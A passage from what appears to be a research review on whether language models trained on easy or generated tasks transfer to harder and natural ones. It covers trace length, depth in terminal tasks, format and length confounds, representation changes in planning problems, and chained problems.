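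Another reinforcement learning method reached the same 16.0% on hard problems using only easy questions. Adding the hard questions lowered this to 10.7%. The evaluator therefore helped more clearly in choosing between finished solutions than in training a generator on hard problems. Sun and colleagues also used problems from all five levels to decide when to stop reinforcement learning, so the hard answers had a small influence on the result.

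Choosing among solutions also helped with programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter generator and evaluator on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of coding tasks. The generator alone solved 6.0% of the interview-level problems and 1.0% of the competition problems. When the evaluator chose the best of 16 programs, these figures rose to 10.7% and 3.0%. The test had only 100 competition problems, so the increase on those was two problems.

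### Long solutions to easy problems

Hard training problems usually have longer solutions, so their benefit could come from the length. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* by comparing two training sets with reasoning traces of matched length. In one set, each example combined two independent easy problems, such as how quickly 48 blacksmiths can shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs are left over after packing. In the other, each example was a single difficult problem, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder begins to slip.

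After training on either set, Qwen2.5-32B solved 33.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems. In a similar experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after training on easy examples, each a single problem with several simple parts, and 10% after training on difficult problems. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is one question.

These results fit the view that easy examples can bring out skills a model already has. Difficulty may still matter, since a test with 30 questions can miss a moderate effect. The results also provide little evidence about problems that require knowledge or methods the model lacks.

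Shen and colleagues next grouped problems of the same difficulty by trace length and trained the larger model on 300 examples from each group. As the length rose from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens, accuracy increased from 87.6% to almost 93% on 500 MATH problems and from 56.9% to over 63% on GPQA-Diamond. But the longest group also contained eight times as much text as the shortest. A comparison with 2,400 short examples would help separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of more training data.

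### Depth in terminal tasks

Length can also be a misleading measure of difficulty in software work. In each turn of a terminal task, an AI agent types commands into a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. An agent may take many turns simply because it works in small steps, but developers often describe a task that takes many turns as long.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of these tasks, work and depth. Work is the number of operations a task requires, which the paper estimates from the number of lines in a reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next commands. Creating 50 files takes a lot of work but only one turn, because a single script can do it. Repairing a server may take many turns if fixing each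 fault reveals another.

Depth in this sense differs from reasoning depth, since an agent can reason at length within one turn. When Huang and colleagues limited agents to a single turn, the agents wrote about twice as much on the tasks they could still solve but issued roughly the same number of commands.

Huang and colleagues estimated a task's depth as the smallest turn limit at which either of two models succeeded. They tried limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, telling the models the limit and stopping them when they reached it. They sampled 734 tasks from six datasets, four created automatically and two written or reviewed by people.

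Of the 296 automatically created tasks that the main model solved, 278 (94%) had a depth of 3 or less. In two of the four datasets, nearly nine in ten solved tasks had a depth of 1, so an agent could complete them without reading any output. The tasks from people were almost as shallow, with 90% at a depth of 3 or less.

The usual measure, turn count, often differed sharply from depth. Across all six datasets, the main model took between 6 and 10 turns on 170 tasks when it had no strict limit, but 96 of those tasks had a depth of 1. A researcher who trained an agent on three-turn tasks and tested it on ten-turn tasks might therefore be comparing tasks of the same depth.

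These figures leave out many of the hardest tasks. The main model failed about half of the automatically created tasks in the sample, and a task it never solves has no depth estimate. Where earlier results were available, Huang and colleagues had also selected tasks that some model had already passed. Deep tasks may well be more common among those left out.

Depth predicted which tasks other models would find hard. For the 105 solved tasks from people, depth correlated at −0.31 with public pass rates after adjusting for the amount of work. The number of turns had no clear relationship with pass rates after adjusting for depth (0.06, confidence interval −0.18 to 0.26).

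Depth also agreed with human judgments of difficulty. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the datasets written by people, the task writers had rated each task easy, medium or hard. Nine of the 11 tasks rated hard had a depth of at least 2, compared with 8 of the 28 rated easy or medium. Among solved tasks, the correlation between depth and rating was 0.55 after adjusting for work.

The authors' ratings correlated with model pass rates at −0.46, which is stronger than most correlations between human measures and model-based difficulty on exam questions. Difficulty labels set during automatic generation correlated at only −0.07 to −0.11. A label that a language model receives or assigns when it writes a task is therefore a poor substitute for the difficulty parameter of an arithmetic or graph generator.

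Huang and colleagues also generated deeper tasks. An agent carried out each part of a task in real software before writing it down, then built the next part from the result. The main model solved 54 of the 105 tasks, and 44 of those had a depth of at least 40. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47%. Most tasks had six parts, so Sonnet's average pass rate of 0.88 per part gives an overall success rate of about 46%, while the weakest model's rate of 0.74 gives about 16%.

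Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on attempts at the deep tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 2.6% to 4.9%, and on another terminal benchmark from 3.4% to 9.1%. This is closer to hard-to-easy than to easy-to-hard transfer. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with training on a similar amount of shallow data, so the improvement may come from practice with terminal tasks in general rather than from the depth of the training tasks.

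## Whether results from generated tasks carry over to natural ones

Training on ScaleLogic's generated proofs raised a model's average score on human-written mathematics and science questions, but models trained this way were still guessing on generated problems about three times as deep as those they trained on. The higher score is evidence that a skill carried over, meaning that practice on generated tasks improved performance on natural ones. It isn't evidence that a regularity carried over, meaning that a pattern in the generated results, such as this limit on extrapolation, also appears in natural results.

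Suppose a model trains on generated proofs up to 10 steps deep and fails on proofs deeper than 30. The training also teaches it to check its work, which raises its score on a university mathematics exam from 50% to 58%. That skill has carried over to the exam, but the 30-step limit may not. Natural proofs can cite known theorems, so a result that takes 40 steps from first principles may take only five in the exam, and the model could then prove it. A weakness could also carry over without a skill. Errors might accumulate over a long software task as they do over a long sum, even if practice with sums made the model no better at software.

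### Gains on natural tasks

Four studies from 2026 trained models on generated data and measured the effect on natural tasks.

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used multi-hop questions about invented people, such as who is the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend. Answering them requires combining facts from several documents, all included in the prompt, and none of the facts are useful outside the invented world. After reinforcement learning on 10,000 of these questions, Qwen3-0.6B's scores on five benchmarks derived from Wikipedia rose by 56% to 131% relative to a low starting point. Training on generated arithmetic word problems also helped.

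In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four kinds of grid puzzle and tested it on competition mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on correct puzzle solutions generated by a DeepSeek model, then used reinforcement learning. One version of the reinforcement learning added a novelty bonus, an extra reward for correct solutions containing steps to which the fine-tuned model assigned low probability.

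He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the task generators and the programs that check the answers. They kept a task only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty setting rose, which left 418 tasks. They tested a model trained on these tasks on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each task in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that requires similar skills.

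In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated data before any ordinary text. The models learned to predict the output of simple programs, such as one that removes duplicates from a list, and then trained on web text, code or mathematics in the usual way.

The table gives one result from each study. HotpotQA is a set of two-hop questions whose answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how closely they match the correct ones. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token.

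| Study | Model | Generated training data | Natural test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 10,000 arithmetic word problems | HotpotQA score | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT | Four kinds of grid puzzle | Hard olympiad problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | 16% | 36% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16,000 instances of 418 tasks | BIG-Bench Extra Hard accuracy | 11.2% | 14.3% |
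| Jiang and colleagues | Small GPT-2-type model | 2.1 million tokens | Web text needed to reach the same loss | 655 million tokens | About 360 million tokens |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, answering every question with its task's most common answer would score 13.1%, 1.2 points below the trained model. On the olympiad problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%.

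### Whether format or longer answers explain the gains

A model can score higher after training because it has learned to put its answer in the format the grader requires. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for using the required answer tags. This raised the HotpotQA score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 0.02 to 0.43, so format explains much of that model's improvement. The same reward hardly changed the score of Qwen3-0.6B, which went from 0.36 to 0.38.

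The result for Qwen3-1.7B is less clear. Kabra and colleagues conclude that format explains none of its gain, but its HotpotQA score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with the format reward alone. This increase is about two thirds of the improvement from training on arithmetic problems, although it could partly be chance because the standard errors are 0.02.

The format test does not rule out a gain from longer answers, and longer answers could also explain part of ScaleLogic's benchmark gains. Kabra and colleagues found that reasoning traces contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training progressed. The model may have been reasoning better, but a longer trace is also more likely to mention the right name.

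Length is an even more likely explanation for the mathematics results. Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to divide solutions to the olympiad problems into short passages, each with one purpose, such as planning or checking. The model's solutions averaged 2.8 passages before fine-tuning on puzzle solutions and 19.6 after. Fine-tuning alone raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 from 9.4% to 27.0%, and reinforcement learning then added at most 2.6 points. Shen and colleagues' work on long solutions to easy problems suggests that long solutions on another subject might have had a similar effect. Training another copy of the original model on equally long solutions that involve no puzzles would help test this.

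The novelty bonus seems to have helped in some other way, because it raised the share of olympiad problems solved from 29% to 36% while shortening the longest runs of calculation and checking. But the test had only 100 problems, and the model solved many of the additional ones only rarely. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in 32 on average has a 36% chance of failing all 32 attempts. The olympiad result with the bonus also comes from the training step that did best on mathematics, rather than the one that did best on puzzles, which may make the bonus look more effective than it was.

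He et al. started with an instruction-tuned model to limit the effect of format, but they also rewarded it for using answer tags during training. On BBH, the trained model outscored the original by 9.3 points with no examples in the prompt, but by only 2.8 points with three solved examples. Showing the original model how to approach each task could therefore replace much of the gain from training. These comparisons don't control for answer length either.

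The tasks in that study were also not independent of the test. Claude invented them using keywords, many of which came from BBH problems and another benchmark. The keywords were too short to reveal answers, but they could steer training toward the skills that BIG-Bench Extra Hard measures.

Jiang and colleagues avoid both concerns in their main results, because predicting the next token of ordinary text requires no answer format or reasoning trace. To check whether the structure of the generated data mattered, they shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which removed the benefit, and shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which greatly reduced it. But they ran these checks on small networks learning algorithmic tasks, so the results do not directly explain the savings on web text. A lower loss does not guarantee better reasoning, although some gains persisted in later tests of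 language and code.

All four studies provide evidence that generated data can help with natural tasks, but weaker evidence that it helps by teaching the intended skill.

### When the better training method depends on the test

In two of the studies, a skill carried over from generated tasks to natural ones, but the training method that did better on the generated tasks did worse on the natural ones. The puzzle figures below are averages over the four kinds of puzzle, with one attempt per puzzle.

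| Model and training | Generated test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, worked solutions | 77% of arithmetic problems | 0.40 on HotpotQA |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 65% of arithmetic problems | 0.48 on HotpotQA |
| OLMo3, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64% of puzzles | 29% of hard olympiad problems |
| OLMo3, reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 57% of puzzles | 36% of hard olympiad problems |

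All four versions did better than the original models on both tests, though the small gain from worked solutions on HotpotQA could be due to chance. The method that did better on generated tasks helped less on natural ones.

Neither reversal is firmly established. With Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning did better on both tests. The two OLMo3 models were almost equally accurate on a single attempt at the olympiad problems, so they differ mainly when given many attempts.

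Maniparambil and colleagues suggest an explanation for the OLMo3 reversal. As accuracy rose during ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles, the model almost stopped proposing tentative ideas and abandoning those that failed. These behaviors rarely helped once it could recognize the right approach to a puzzle. The first approach fails more often on hard mathematics, and training with the novelty bonus preserved more of this exploration. But the direct evidence is thin. Sixteen olympiad problems were solved only by the model with the bonus, and just 3 of its 24 successful attempts on them showed the pattern of exploration the researchers were looking for.

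### Harder problems and unfamiliar forms

The surface can matter more than difficulty even when the procedure stays exactly the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* compares the two kinds of change using planning problems that ask for the shortest time in which someone could complete a task, with unlimited help. Each problem appears as text, as a graph and as input to a short computer program. A simplified version of one problem looks like this as text and as a graph:

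> Prepare the salad (30 minutes). Prepare the dressing (10 minutes). Combine and serve them (5 minutes), once both are ready.
>
> 1→3, 2→3. Times: 1 = 30, 2 = 10, 3 = 5.

The answer is 35 minutes in both cases, because one person can make the dressing while another prepares the salad. In graph terms, it is the length of the longest path.

To test easy-to-hard transfer, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 802 problems with a complexity (vertices plus edges) of at most 14, then tested them on more complex problems in the same form. Reinforcement learning and both methods that trained on reasoning traces improved accuracy on the harder problems, but answer-only fine-tuning did not.

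The researchers also trained models on one form at all levels of complexity and tested them on the others. Transfer was mostly close to zero or negative. Even where transfer was statistically significant, the models were much less accurate than on the form they had trained on. One model trained on graphs added all the times together in text problems, which would give 45 minutes for the salad.

The failure is striking because the text problems number every step and state which steps must come first, so models only had to recognize that the text described a graph. Larger models in the experiment showed the same pattern, as did models from two other developers. The researchers did not train models above 8 billion parameters, because larger ones already did reasonably well on the task.

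Training on graphs still helped prepare the model for training on text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on text solved 78.2% of the text problems, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on text alone. When the researchers rewrote the problems in African American Vernacular English without changing the underlying plans, the accuracy of the model trained on both fell to 57.3%, a drop of about 21 points due to the wording alone.

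These results show a weakness in experiments that hold the surface fixed. They make it easier to attribute a drop in accuracy to difficulty, but such experiments leave out the change that these models handled worst. A model could solve every hard instance with a method that works only for one vocabulary and format, and the experiment would not detect this. Natural tasks often change wording and difficulty together.

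A better experiment would vary both difficulty and form. Suppose a model trained on easy graphs solves 95% of new easy graphs, 80% of hard graphs, 40% of easy text problems and 30% of hard text problems. The graph results alone would suggest good transfer, but the model fails most text problems, even easy ones. Researchers who tested only hard text problems would wrongly blame difficulty for a failure caused mostly by the change in form.

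The transfer from puzzles to mathematics is consistent with these results, because a model can improve on a new subject by learning general habits, such as checking its work, without learning to recognize a particular procedure in a new form. The planning experiments test whether a model can recognize the procedure.

### Whether regularities should extend to natural tasks

The main argument that results from generated tasks carry over to natural ones is that many natural problems have the same serial structure. An engineer may have to repair one fault before discovering the next, just as a model has to complete one string operation before starting another. Whatever the subject, a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, and errors accumulate over written steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5's overall success rate on the deep terminal tasks in the previous section is consistent with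 this argument.

Models can fail on natural tasks for reasons that generated tasks exclude. A chemistry question may depend on a fact that the model never learned, and better multi-step reasoning will not supply it. Accuracy on such questions may depend more on how rare the fact is than on how many steps the solution takes.

Natural goals can also be ambiguous. If a customer asks a model to make a website load faster, the model has to decide whether it may remove features or reduce image quality. Generated tasks with an exact answer key don't require this kind of judgment, so their results don't show how it changes as tasks get harder.

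Wrong labels can make a model's accuracy appear to fall as questions get harder. If 2% of the labels are wrong on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones.

Several kinds of difficulty may also change together, and the common measures often identify different questions as hard. Even stating a limit such as "three times the training depth" requires a reliable way to count depth.

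These objections apply more strongly to exact numbers than to general patterns. Errors should accumulate in natural tasks that require many dependent steps, but there is little reason to expect models to fail at the same multiple of their training depth as they do on generated tasks. A limit measured on generated tasks is also not a safe estimate of the worst case, because natural problems may add obstacles. They may also allow a quick solution from knowledge, as with the proof that cites a theorem.

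### Chaining natural problems together

Researchers can test the argument about serial structure more directly by linking natural problems so that each one needs the answer to the one before. The projects h1 and R-Horizon chain natural problems into longer ones in this way. A short chain might look like this:

> A baker packs 6 boxes with 8 rolls in each. How many rolls does she pack? Call the answer A.
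>
> A train has 5 cars with A seats in each. How many seats does it have?

The answers are 48 and 240. The number of links controls the difficulty, but people wrote the individual problems. MuSiQue, one of the benchmarks that Kabra and colleagues used, similarly joins single-hop factual questions into questions with two to four hops.

A chain mainly measures whether a model can keep applying a skill it already has. If a model solves 95% of the problems separately and its errors are independent, it should solve about 66% of chains of eight problems. If it solves only 45% of them, something about combining the problems accounts for the 21-point shortfall.

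The 21-point gap could come from the extra text rather than the links between problems. A researcher can check by putting the same eight problems in one prompt, with the missing numbers filled in so that none depends on another. If the model solves all eight 60% of the time, the longer prompt and answer explain 6 of the 21 points, and the need to carry results forward explains the other 15.

Chains of factual questions need another control, because a model may remember the final answer without working through the intermediate steps. CofCA, one benchmark in Kabra and colleagues' study, uses questions rewritten to remove facts that models could have memorized. CofCA and MuSiQue also provide the intermediate answers, so researchers can see which step a model first gets wrong.

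Chaining leaves out other kinds of difficulty. Solving eight school problems in a row does not require the insight that an olympiad problem does. A problem must also have a definite answer to supply the next one's missing number, which excludes most ambiguous goals. Chained problems can therefore test whether limits on serial reasoning extend to human-written material, but not whether a model trained on easy problems can find the ideas that harder ones need.
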